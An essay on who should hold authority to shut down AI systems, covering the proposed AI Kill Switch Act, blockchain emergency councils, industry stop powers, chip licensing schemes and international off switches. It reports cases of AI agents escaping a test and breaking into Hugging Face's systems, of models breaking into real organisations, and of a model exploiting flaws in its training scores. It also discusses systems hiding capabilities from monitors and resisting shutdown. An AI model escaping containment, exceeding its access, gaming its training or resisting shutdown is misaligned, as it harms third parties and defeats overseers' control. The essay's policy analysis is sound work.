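In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

Days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US Congress. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, cites both the incident and the June order, for which, in its words, the government "had to awkwardly use an export law".

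The bill covers companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that only publishes its model's weights would apparently be exempt. However, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions by rule every year and consider how companies distribute their weights.

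Companies would have to remain able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

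The secretary could issue an emergency order through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but could issue it even if both objected.

**What counts as an incident.** The secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill defines four kinds:

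- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

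Only the second kind requires serious harm. The secretary could therefore act before a catastrophe, but might also shut down a widely used system over unintended behaviour that had harmed nobody.

The definition fits the two events behind the bill poorly. In the June case, people had jailbroken Fable to obtain restricted information. The model had not obviously pursued a goal of its own, and Amazon's research might count as structured testing, so the bill would probably not have authorised the order its sponsors cite. The Hugging Face incident is a closer match, but it began during a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the testing exclusion applied. The government's best reply would be that a test is no longer structured once the agents have escaped from it.

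Any action the secretary orders must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and may range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company must carry out the order and, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review. The secretary must also report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline.

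A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an order during a case, and the bill doesn't prohibit that, but it doesn't require the court to decide quickly.

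The secretary could fine a company that disobeys up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At $20 million a day, the fines would equal a year's revenue from the system in 25 days for a company just above the revenue threshold, but would take almost seven years to do so for a company earning $50 billion a year from its system. The fine alone might therefore not make the larger company comply quickly. The secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

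Under the bill, an order would not expire on its own. The secretary would not have to renew it, review it after a set time or specify what the company must fix before restarting. The company would also have little time to request reconsideration. In June, Anthropic and the government took 18 days to agree on a repair. Under the bill, Anthropic would have lost its right to request reconsideration 16 days before that agreement. After 60 days, it could no longer go to court, and if it repaired the system later than that, it could restart only if the secretary chose to lift the order.

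The bill would still improve on the June order by naming who decides, limiting the grounds for an order, requiring a proportionate response and letting the company go to court. Congress would also learn why the secretary had acted. But a mistaken order could last as long as a correct one, and the bill provides no compensation for the company or its users.

### A rival bill and the prospects for both

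On the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the oversight core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft the pair had released about seven weeks earlier. Four other representatives, from both parties, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

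In September 2026, Amodei suggested placing evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks on what new models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez objects that the proposal addresses how fast developers build new models, but not how to stop one already running.

Audits could prevent some emergencies, and evaluators inside a company might notice a problem much sooner than an outside official would. But the government helped test Fable before its release, and the dispute still arose three days later. Rules for stopping a model after release are therefore needed even when it has been checked beforehand.

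Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act had gone to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the session between the November elections and the new year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

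## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The AI Kill Switch Act would let one cabinet secretary take a model offline, while Arbitrum's council needs nine signatures to change a single setting. Whether AI shutdowns should have a similar signature requirement depends on how alike the two cases are.

In both blockchain projects and AI, harm can happen faster than ordinary procedures can stop it. The Drift thieves needed 12 minutes, while a regulator using the EU's AI Act may give a provider 15 working days. The power to stop an AI system is also dangerous, since whoever holds it can cut off hundreds of millions of people or threaten to. This power is closer to the power to pause a blockchain than the power to upgrade it, because a shutdown order doesn't change the model. The provider already has the equivalent of upgrade power, since it can retrain the model or change its filters.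 But an authority that decides when a model may restart can gain some of that power indirectly, by refusing to allow a restart until the provider makes the changes the authority wants.

AI shutdown authority also involves a choice between a small group that can act quickly and a large group that acts more slowly. The same error formulas apply to a language model and a lending contract, but each error has different consequences in the two cases.

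### Signatures that stop nothing by themselves

When three keyholders sign, the lending contract pauses without anyone else's agreement. An AI council's signatures would only be an instruction to others, such as the provider's staff, a cloud company or whoever controls the chips. They could ignore a valid order or obey an invalid one, so the signature threshold would work only to the extent that they were willing to check it. The council also could not prevent the provider from switching off its own servers. Perez adds that the permissions needed for a lasting halt may be split among several firms, so they would have to act together to stop a system.

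Stopping more than a single contract on a blockchain also requires people's cooperation. Sui's freeze worked because its validators refused to process the thief's transactions. Human involvement can be a safeguard, too. Drift's contracts automatically accepted two valid approvals, whereas an engineer asked to hand over control of an exchange might have phoned someone to check first.

An AI council could still use signatures to prove who gave an order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Requiring a signed order would have defeated that trick. But an AI system may resist being stopped, which a smart contract never does, so Perez argues that shutdown must rely on controls the system cannot alter.

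### Copies and programs that keep running

Thousands of computers run Ethereum, but they follow one shared record, so a pause takes effect on all of them. The operators who rejected the 2016 fork and continued Ethereum Classic were an exception. With downloaded AI models, such splits are normal because everyone with a copy decides separately whether to keep running it. Stopping one host may only send its users to another. A stop also achieves less if rival models can do the same thing, which was part of Anthropic's complaint about the June order.

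A partial stop can still be worthwhile. A company that rents chips to run a large model for many users depends on a cloud provider, which can cut off its access. Someone with a private copy on a few machines is harder to stop but can run far fewer agents at once.

It may also be possible to stop an agent without touching the model. Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only when a program carries it out, and that ordinary measures such as revoking a password or cutting a connection can stop the program. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were, though only after the agents had broken into its systems. But this approach requires every target to defend itself, and a target that doesn't notice the intrusion gets no protection.

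### When the stop does the damage

A short pause in lending is mostly an inconvenience, but a hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients could lose lives if the model disappeared without warning. The hospital bears that cost whether or not the danger behind the stop was real. If a stop would prevent the whole harm, it is worth ordering when:

chance that the danger is real > cost of the stop ÷ harm prevented

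Suppose pausing the lending contract costs users $100,000 and could prevent a $50 million theft. A 0.2% chance of a real attack is enough to justify the pause. If withdrawing a widely used model costs the people who depend on it $200 million and could prevent $1 billion of harm, the chance of that harm has to exceed 20% to justify the withdrawal. These invented figures illustrate why a council that is right to pause a contract on one ambiguous alert might be wrong to withdraw a model on similar evidence.

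The cost of a stop depends partly on how it happens. If customers can switch to a substitute, a mistaken stop does less harm, which makes it easier to act early. If the cost falls to $20 million, for example, a 2% chance of harm is enough to justify stopping. According to Perez, Fable already sent requests on certain dangerous subjects to a weaker model, so a provider could prepare to send every request to one in an emergency.

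But they have to exist beforehand. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates a country's energy diverts power to its own computing, causing the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water to shut down. Even after the agent is switched off, restarting the plants takes days, and people have no other water supply in the meantime.

### People who cannot leave

Rollups protect users partly by giving them time to withdraw before a change takes effect. This works when the people at risk are the users, but AI can also harm others, whom an exit window doesn't help. Hugging Face couldn't have protected itself by closing an OpenAI account, and the pedestrian dragged by a Cruise taxi wasn't a passenger. Perez also imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child, who has no account and doesn't understand the system.

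Blockchain users can be in the same position. The KelpDAO theft left Aave with bad debt, which exposed Aave's depositors to a fault in a bridge that many of them had probably never used. Outsiders need a way to raise the alarm and someone who has to respond, which for the child could be as simple as a switch on the oven.

The right to leave still has some use with AI. A hospital that distrusts whoever holds the shutdown authority can sign up with a second provider or keep a downloaded model in reserve. But this protects the hospital only from a wrongful stop. If the authority fails to stop a dangerous system, people who never used it may be harmed.

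### Why an AI council would have no obvious end

Rollup projects plan to shrink their councils as people come to trust the proof system. They can do so because a given batch of transactions has only one correct set of balances, which gives the proof system an exact standard to check results against.

Nobody has an equivalent standard for a model's behaviour. Two models asked how to treat a patient may give different answers that are both acceptable, or give the same wrong answer. Tests of a model's intentions are weaker still. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught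 the model to do well on them.

The closest substitute for a proof is a developer's written argument that its models are safe enough, with an outsider to check it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes such an argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general was very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe.

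In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

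Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and their conclusions didn't change. With more access, they might have found better reasons to trust the safeguards or further reasons to doubt them.

METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk. By November, METR had seen much more of the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

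Outsiders can't fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. L2BEAT, by contrast, requires rollups to publish the code of their proof systems, so anyone with the skills can look for faults.

It matters why the risk is low, because capabilities are likely to grow. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one and both its training and its safeguards to fail. If the chance that the model is capable enough is 1% and the chance of both failing is 10%, the overall risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%. These figures are also invented, but any safety argument that relies mainly on weak capabilities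 gets weaker as models become more capable.

People can come to trust a proof system after it has run unchanged for years while they looked for bugs. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so one model's good record may not carry over to the next. Anthropic relies partly on its record, arguing that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. But it also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", and Cotra considers it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. A council that dissolved itself because one model had behaved well would also give up its power over that model's successors.

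### Should the authority grow or tighten?

If limited capabilities are what keeps the risk low, shutdown authority should arguably grow as models improve. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the underlying problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems, at time t, to do things with serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap between the two widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. The power to stop a model is part of C_control, so if that power stays the same while models improve, other safeguards have to improve to keep the gap from widening.

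Many AI safety researchers believe that alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan themselves take a position between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate. This makes it difficult to write a rule that expands authority automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. An authority tied to measured capability could therefore expand too late.

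The lack of an end date also supports stricter limits on an AI council, because there is more time for someone to capture or seriously misuse it. If the chance of that is 1% each year, it is about 3% over three years but 26% over thirty. Keeping the thirty-year risk at 3% would require a yearly chance of about 0.1%. A blockchain project might tolerate a loosely controlled council for the few years its code needs to mature, but that reasoning doesn't apply to an AI council with no end date.

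Courts can enforce some limits, but not always quickly or completely. Perez gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, after which the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, partly because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order to the same effect, and an appeals court held that this didn't violate the first ruling. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

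A council could be given more authority and stricter limits at the same time. As models improve, it could cover more systems and act faster, while each order still expired unless someone justified renewing it. But more hospitals and businesses will probably depend on a more capable model, and control over it will be worth more to anyone who wants to abuse it. The harm from a wrongful stop therefore rises along with the harm from a missed one. METR's finding is a reason to expect missed stops to become more harmful, but it doesn't establish which harm will grow faster.

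### What older industries do

Other industries have permanent stopping powers and don't expect to outgrow them. Perez compares several, and each resembles a different AI problem:

| System | Who can stop it | Usual evidence | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone present | A visible hazard | A user halting their own agent |
| Process plant | Qualified operators and regulators | A reading past a preset limit | Withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on |
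| Railway | Drivers and controllers, with alarms from passengers | Signals defined in a rule book | Halting agents that work across several companies |
| Aircraft fleet | National regulators | Early findings after accidents | Withdrawing one model from everyone |

The escalator rule works only if people know they may press the stop button. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's transit authority ran a campaign about the buttons after the escalator death there in early 2026. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. That is only one case, but it suggests that users of AI agents also need a stop control they can find. Giving every user a button that stopped the whole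 model would be reckless, because one prank could cut off everyone else.

Process plants are a better guide to shutdown authority among a company's own staff. Stopping a chemical reaction abruptly can cause an explosion or a leak, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. After a 2012 fire at a Richmond refinery, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge the authority to order one. An AI company could divide the roles similarly, since an engineer may notice a danger long before an executive does.

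American environmental law also lets the federal regulator issue an emergency order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court first isn't practicable. The regulator's power is permanent, but each order expires. An AI shutdown authority without an end date would need the same arrangement.

A stopped system can still be dangerous. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes to hold it. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. A halted AI agent may likewise leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems are still carrying out, so Perez argues that stopping an agent cleanly requires closing each of them in turn.

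Aviation is the closest match for withdrawing a hosted model, because a regulator can ground every aircraft of one design at once. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US regulator grounded the model in March 2019 on preliminary evidence, but let aircraft already in the air land. The order had no end date, and the regulator lifted it in November 2020 after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The government's June restrictions on Anthropic ended in a similar way after the company built a new classifier, but there were no published criteria for what would count as a repair.

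Evidence that a system is safe to return to service is also weaker for AI than for aircraft. Regulators recertified the 737 MAX after changes to its software and pilot training. Anthropic could measure how often its classifier blocked one known technique, but nobody could certify that every other technique would fail. An AI authority that copied aviation could therefore require proof that a known fault was fixed before a model returned, but not proof that the model was safe in general.

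Aviation also has several regulators that can act independently. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, and Europe one day before, so the slower US decision didn't keep the aircraft flying everywhere. Having several AI authorities could similarly protect against one of them failing to order a necessary stop, though it would also lead to more wrongful stops. But a country can keep a grounded aircraft out of its airspace, while banning a model may not protect it from attacks by agents running on that model abroad.

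## Who could hold AI shutdown authority

Aviation regulators are responsible for grounding unsafe aircraft, but nobody has the equivalent responsibility for AI. Half of American adults think AI development should pause, according to a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). Lawmakers want a kill switch, but Klaassen and Frazier point out that it is still unclear who would use it, what it would turn off and when. The candidates differ in what they know, how fast they can act and what they would lose by stopping a model.

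### The developer

A developer runs its own model, holds the logs and needs nobody's permission to withdraw it. It can also try something gentler first, such as a new filter. Some people in the industry therefore want companies to get the engineering right themselves and let independent evaluators question them, much as auditors do, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

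Developers do sometimes stop work at their own expense. Perez reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back some of the training of its Mythos Preview model after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how the training scored it. In April the company froze some of its training environments. But both decisions concerned training, not a model in public use, and Anthropic disclosed them only in August.

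Developers can have the logs and still not understand them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

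A developer that withdraws a model loses revenue at once, and customers may not return if rival models stay available. It may also have huge bills. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Outside evaluators can warn the company and publish what they find, but they can't overrule it.

### A government department

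Supporters of a government switch argue that companies can't deal with each other's emergencies. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A regulator might also need to stop several companies at once. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lieu cites the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and, by the office's account, roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

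That incident is weaker support than it seems, because a department can't order a company to stop its agents until it knows who runs them, and at first nobody knew. Apart from their intelligence agencies, governments depend mostly on what companies report. In California, reports of serious AI incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to an office in its financial regulator. Perez notes that neither state's law ensures the recipient has the expertise to act on the reports.

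A government department can act quickly. In June, Anthropic's models went offline about a day after Amazon's warning. But governments also buy AI, compete with other countries over it and quarrel with the companies that make it. The Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 under a purchasing law normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* A shutdown power would give officials another way to retaliate. Officials may also be reluctant to stop systems their own armed forces use. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own military by default.

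Courts and legislatures can check a department only if they have a standard to hold it to. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that the United States has great power over the leading models but no coherent legal framework for using it.

If a country has no leading AI developers, its shutdown switch might not reach the systems it fears. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, sums up the objection that a British switch would do nothing about systems created in the United States.

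### Courts and independent regulators

A court hears both sides, earns nothing from AI and can compel a company that refuses to cooperate. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how American authorities could cut the power to an escaped AI system, and concludes that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts.

However, judges see only the evidence that someone brings them, and they usually get involved late. A lawsuit suits a harm that continues for months much better than an AI agent that is currently breaking into computers. Of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's incident data, 28 rested on public law, which mostly concerns what governments may do. In one, an Australian court set aside a debt in 2019 after an automated government system had issued false notices.

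An independent regulator could supervise AI continuously. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI supervision to resemble bank supervision, in which a supervisor works inside the bank but is paid by the state or through an industry levy. The supervisor starts with letters and can escalate to withdrawing the bank's licence. The mild measures work partly because the bank knows severe ones are available.

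A regulator can still fail to use its strongest powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the most severe, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI regulator would have similar reasons to hesitate. Users would notice immediately if it withdrew a popular model, but nobody would see a disaster it had prevented. Companies can appeal against an order to stop, whereas people at risk may never learn that the regulator considered one. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing decisions not to act, as well as decisions to act.

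### Cloud, chip and power companies

The people who can carry out a shutdown often have no authority to order one. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and colleagues, 2026) calls them "intervention owners". A cloud company can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, even if the model's developer is unknown or refuses to help. It can also stop a downloaded model running on its servers, which the developer can't do.

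A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses but may not know what the customer is doing with it. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore stress that whoever orders a stop must work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to confirm it worked. Answering those questions could take much longer than disconnecting the chip.

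Businesses that use agents can sometimes intervene more precisely. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account.

Cutting electricity is much less precise and may not work. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. They would first have to find the hardware, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

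A cloud company loses fees when it shuts down a customer's model, but it could gain from shutting down a rival's. Amazon reported the weakness in Fable despite its stake in Anthropic, so a financial interest doesn't always stop a company from reporting a problem. Customers can sue over a wrongful shutdown, but their claims would rest mostly on their contracts.

### International bodies and mixed councils

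The case for an international body is that if one country stops its own AI, it may fall behind a country that doesn't. Buterin criticises export controls for assuming that one side is trustworthy and the other isn't, and would rather limit everyone equally. Members of an international body would still have models to sell, even though the body itself wouldn't, and the country with the best models would have the most to lose from a shutdown.

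Such a body could also inspect only what its members allowed. Members might allow a lot, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. But inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model is likely to do. Unless countries agreed beforehand on the grounds for a shutdown, diplomats would have to negotiate them during the emergency. It is also hard to see who could make a powerful country comply.

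A mixed council would include people from several of these groups, so no one group could decide alone. Developers would contribute knowledge of the models, governments would contribute intelligence, and outsiders would have less to gain from either decision. In Elem and Talmon's terms, spreading the authority reduces the standing cost of trusting a few people, but incidents do damage for longer.

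Members could check each other, but only if they had separate sources of information. A council of twelve that relied on the developer's briefing would know only what the developer chose to tell it. Members might also share an interest in keeping the AI running, for example if the government wanted to stay ahead of China and the company wanted to keep its customers. The council would still need someone else to carry out its orders.

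### Perez's stop powers at several sites

Perez would divide the task of stopping AI rather than assign it all to one body. Everyone who controls a point where an agent can be halted would have to maintain a working way to stop it there and use it when ordered. The person giving the order wouldn't need to own the stopping mechanism. Before a company deployed an agent, all the firms needed to stop it would have to agree on a plan.

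The agency overseeing the system could also give emergency orders to cloud companies, firms that host models and the services that connect agents to their tools, but only to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would specify the activity to stop, the reasons, what would have to change before the activity could resume, and who could certify the change. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and anyone affected could get a prompt review. This would fill several gaps in the AI Kill Switch Act, which sets no expiry date and doesn't cover the cloud companies behind a model.

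The plan's weakness is coordination. From 2008, security companies, internet registries and others worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A legal duty to comply would help, but not when one of the firms is in a country that doesn't recognise the order. More sites also mean more people an impostor could trick into stopping something, so Perez would require each of them to verify both the order and the sender's authority.

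### An international off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They call this capability an "Off Switch" and distinguish it from a "Halt", the moratorium that would follow if governments used it. They expect a Halt to be necessary eventually, perhaps for decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers human extinction likely if AI development continues on its present course.

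They argue that people who doubt this should still want the switch. Governments would need much the same ability to monitor and restrict AI if they were worried about terrorism or a destabilising arms race. Building the switch wouldn't commit anyone to using it, and it would probably be too late to build it during an emergency.

Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three alternatives: a race led by the US government, light regulation, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate their plan as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for a bad regime becoming permanent. These ratings are their own judgements, but the last one is a significant concession, because a body able to stop AI everywhere could decide who gets to use it. They also acknowledge that the switch would be difficult to build and would delay AI's benefits.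 Much of the design is undecided, including which institutions would run the switch, and their agenda lists about 400 research questions across all the scenarios.

### Chips that need a licence to keep running

One way to build such a switch is to put it in the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks through each new AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential function and works like this:

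1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero and its part of the chip won't run.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever grants permission.
3. That authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

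Under this design, a chip needs continuing permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Tampering is difficult because there are so many blocks, and a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a leading Nvidia chip. But the design is for future chips and would not affect those already in use.

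A licence of this kind works on only one chip, so the authority can refuse to license one company's chips while everyone else's keep running. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes an earlier scheme that also gives each chip its own licence, using software built into existing hardware. Under the licensing scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), an expired licence could slow the chip instead of stopping it, which would be less disruptive for a hospital that needed time to switch systems.

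Petrie leaves open who would grant permission, but suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement. Several parties would have to cooperate to use the signing keys, so a thief could not get unlimited licences by robbing just one of them.

### Buterin's three signatures

Buterin suggests a scheme designed to prevent such targeting. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if three major international bodies each provided a signature every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

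The three bodies' weekly signatures would not name any device, so anyone could copy them and use them on any chip. The bodies could therefore stop one company's chips only by stopping everyone's. Buterin would accept this because a law that orders people to shut down can gradually acquire exemptions, especially for armed forces. Under this scheme, a government that wanted to keep its own chips running would have to keep its rivals' running too. It might still try to make chips without the lock, so Buterin adds random inspections.

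The drawback is that the bodies couldn't use the scheme against one dangerous model. Withholding the weekly signature to stop a rogue agent would also stop the chips running a hospital's software. Buterin would therefore first try making users, developers and the companies that deploy AI legally liable for harm, and would support the hardware pause only if convinced that liability wasn't enough. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He regards the pause as a stopgap, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

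### When doing nothing means stop

Most emergency councils guard a system that runs until someone stops it. Renewable licences reverse this, so that the system stops unless someone gives permission again. The same council with the same threshold then gives very different people control:

| Rule for a council that needs 9 of 12 signatures | Members who can cause a stop | Members who can prevent one |
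|---|---|---|
| The system runs until the council stops it | 9 | 4 |
| The system stops unless the council renews permission | 4 | 9 |

Four members who refuse to sign can keep a dangerous system running in the first case and shut down a healthy one in the second. Buterin's proposal requires three signatures, so any one of the three bodies can stop the world's industrial AI chips by withholding its own.

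A council can restore the original balance by changing the threshold. If permission needs only four of 12 signatures, a stop again requires nine members to withhold theirs. But a member who is asleep still makes a stop more likely when permission must be renewed, and less likely when the system runs by default.

Buterin expects that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it. That depends on the three bodies almost never missing a weekly signature. Suppose each independently fails to sign on time one week in a thousand, or about once every 19 years. Together they must produce 156 signatures a year, and missing any one would cause a worldwide stop, so the chance of at least one accidental stop is about 14% a year. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would fall to about 0.016%, but a deliberate stop would then require two bodies to agree.

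The 2024 scheme recommends storing a few licences in advance, which also reduces accidental shutdowns, but a chip with four weeks of licences can run for four weeks after the authority refuses to renew them. Even without a reserve, a weekly signature can take up to seven days to expire. That delay is short enough for a deliberate slowdown of the whole industry but much too long for stopping an agent that is attacking a hospital.

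Lost and stolen keys also have opposite effects in the two systems. If the keyholders of the lending contract lose too many keys, nobody can pause it. If an attacker destroyed all the keys for Petrie's licences, the chips would stop permanently, while a thief who stole enough of them could keep any chip running. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

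Renewal is attractive mainly because someone has to justify letting the system continue. Perez sees it as a partial answer to laws that leave companies to judge whether their own systems have become dangerous, though he says everything depends on who decides and on what evidence. Nobody can yet prove that a leading model is safe, so an authority that required proof would have to stop them all. If it required less, it might soon approve renewals every week out of habit.

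Under Perez's emergency orders, AI systems would keep running unless the agency intervened, and a shutdown would end unless the agency renewed its order. Under Buterin's scheme, by contrast, inaction would start a shutdown.

### One named person or a group?

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the debate has neglected the people who make these decisions. They want every AI company to name the person responsible for each important decision, rather than a committee or a job title. The company would also have to give a date, a measurable number and evidence that somebody had used or tested the power to stop. If a manager overrode a warning and the model then caused harm, the public record would include the manager's name. A company could start publishing this without waiting for a law. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest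 in the idea.

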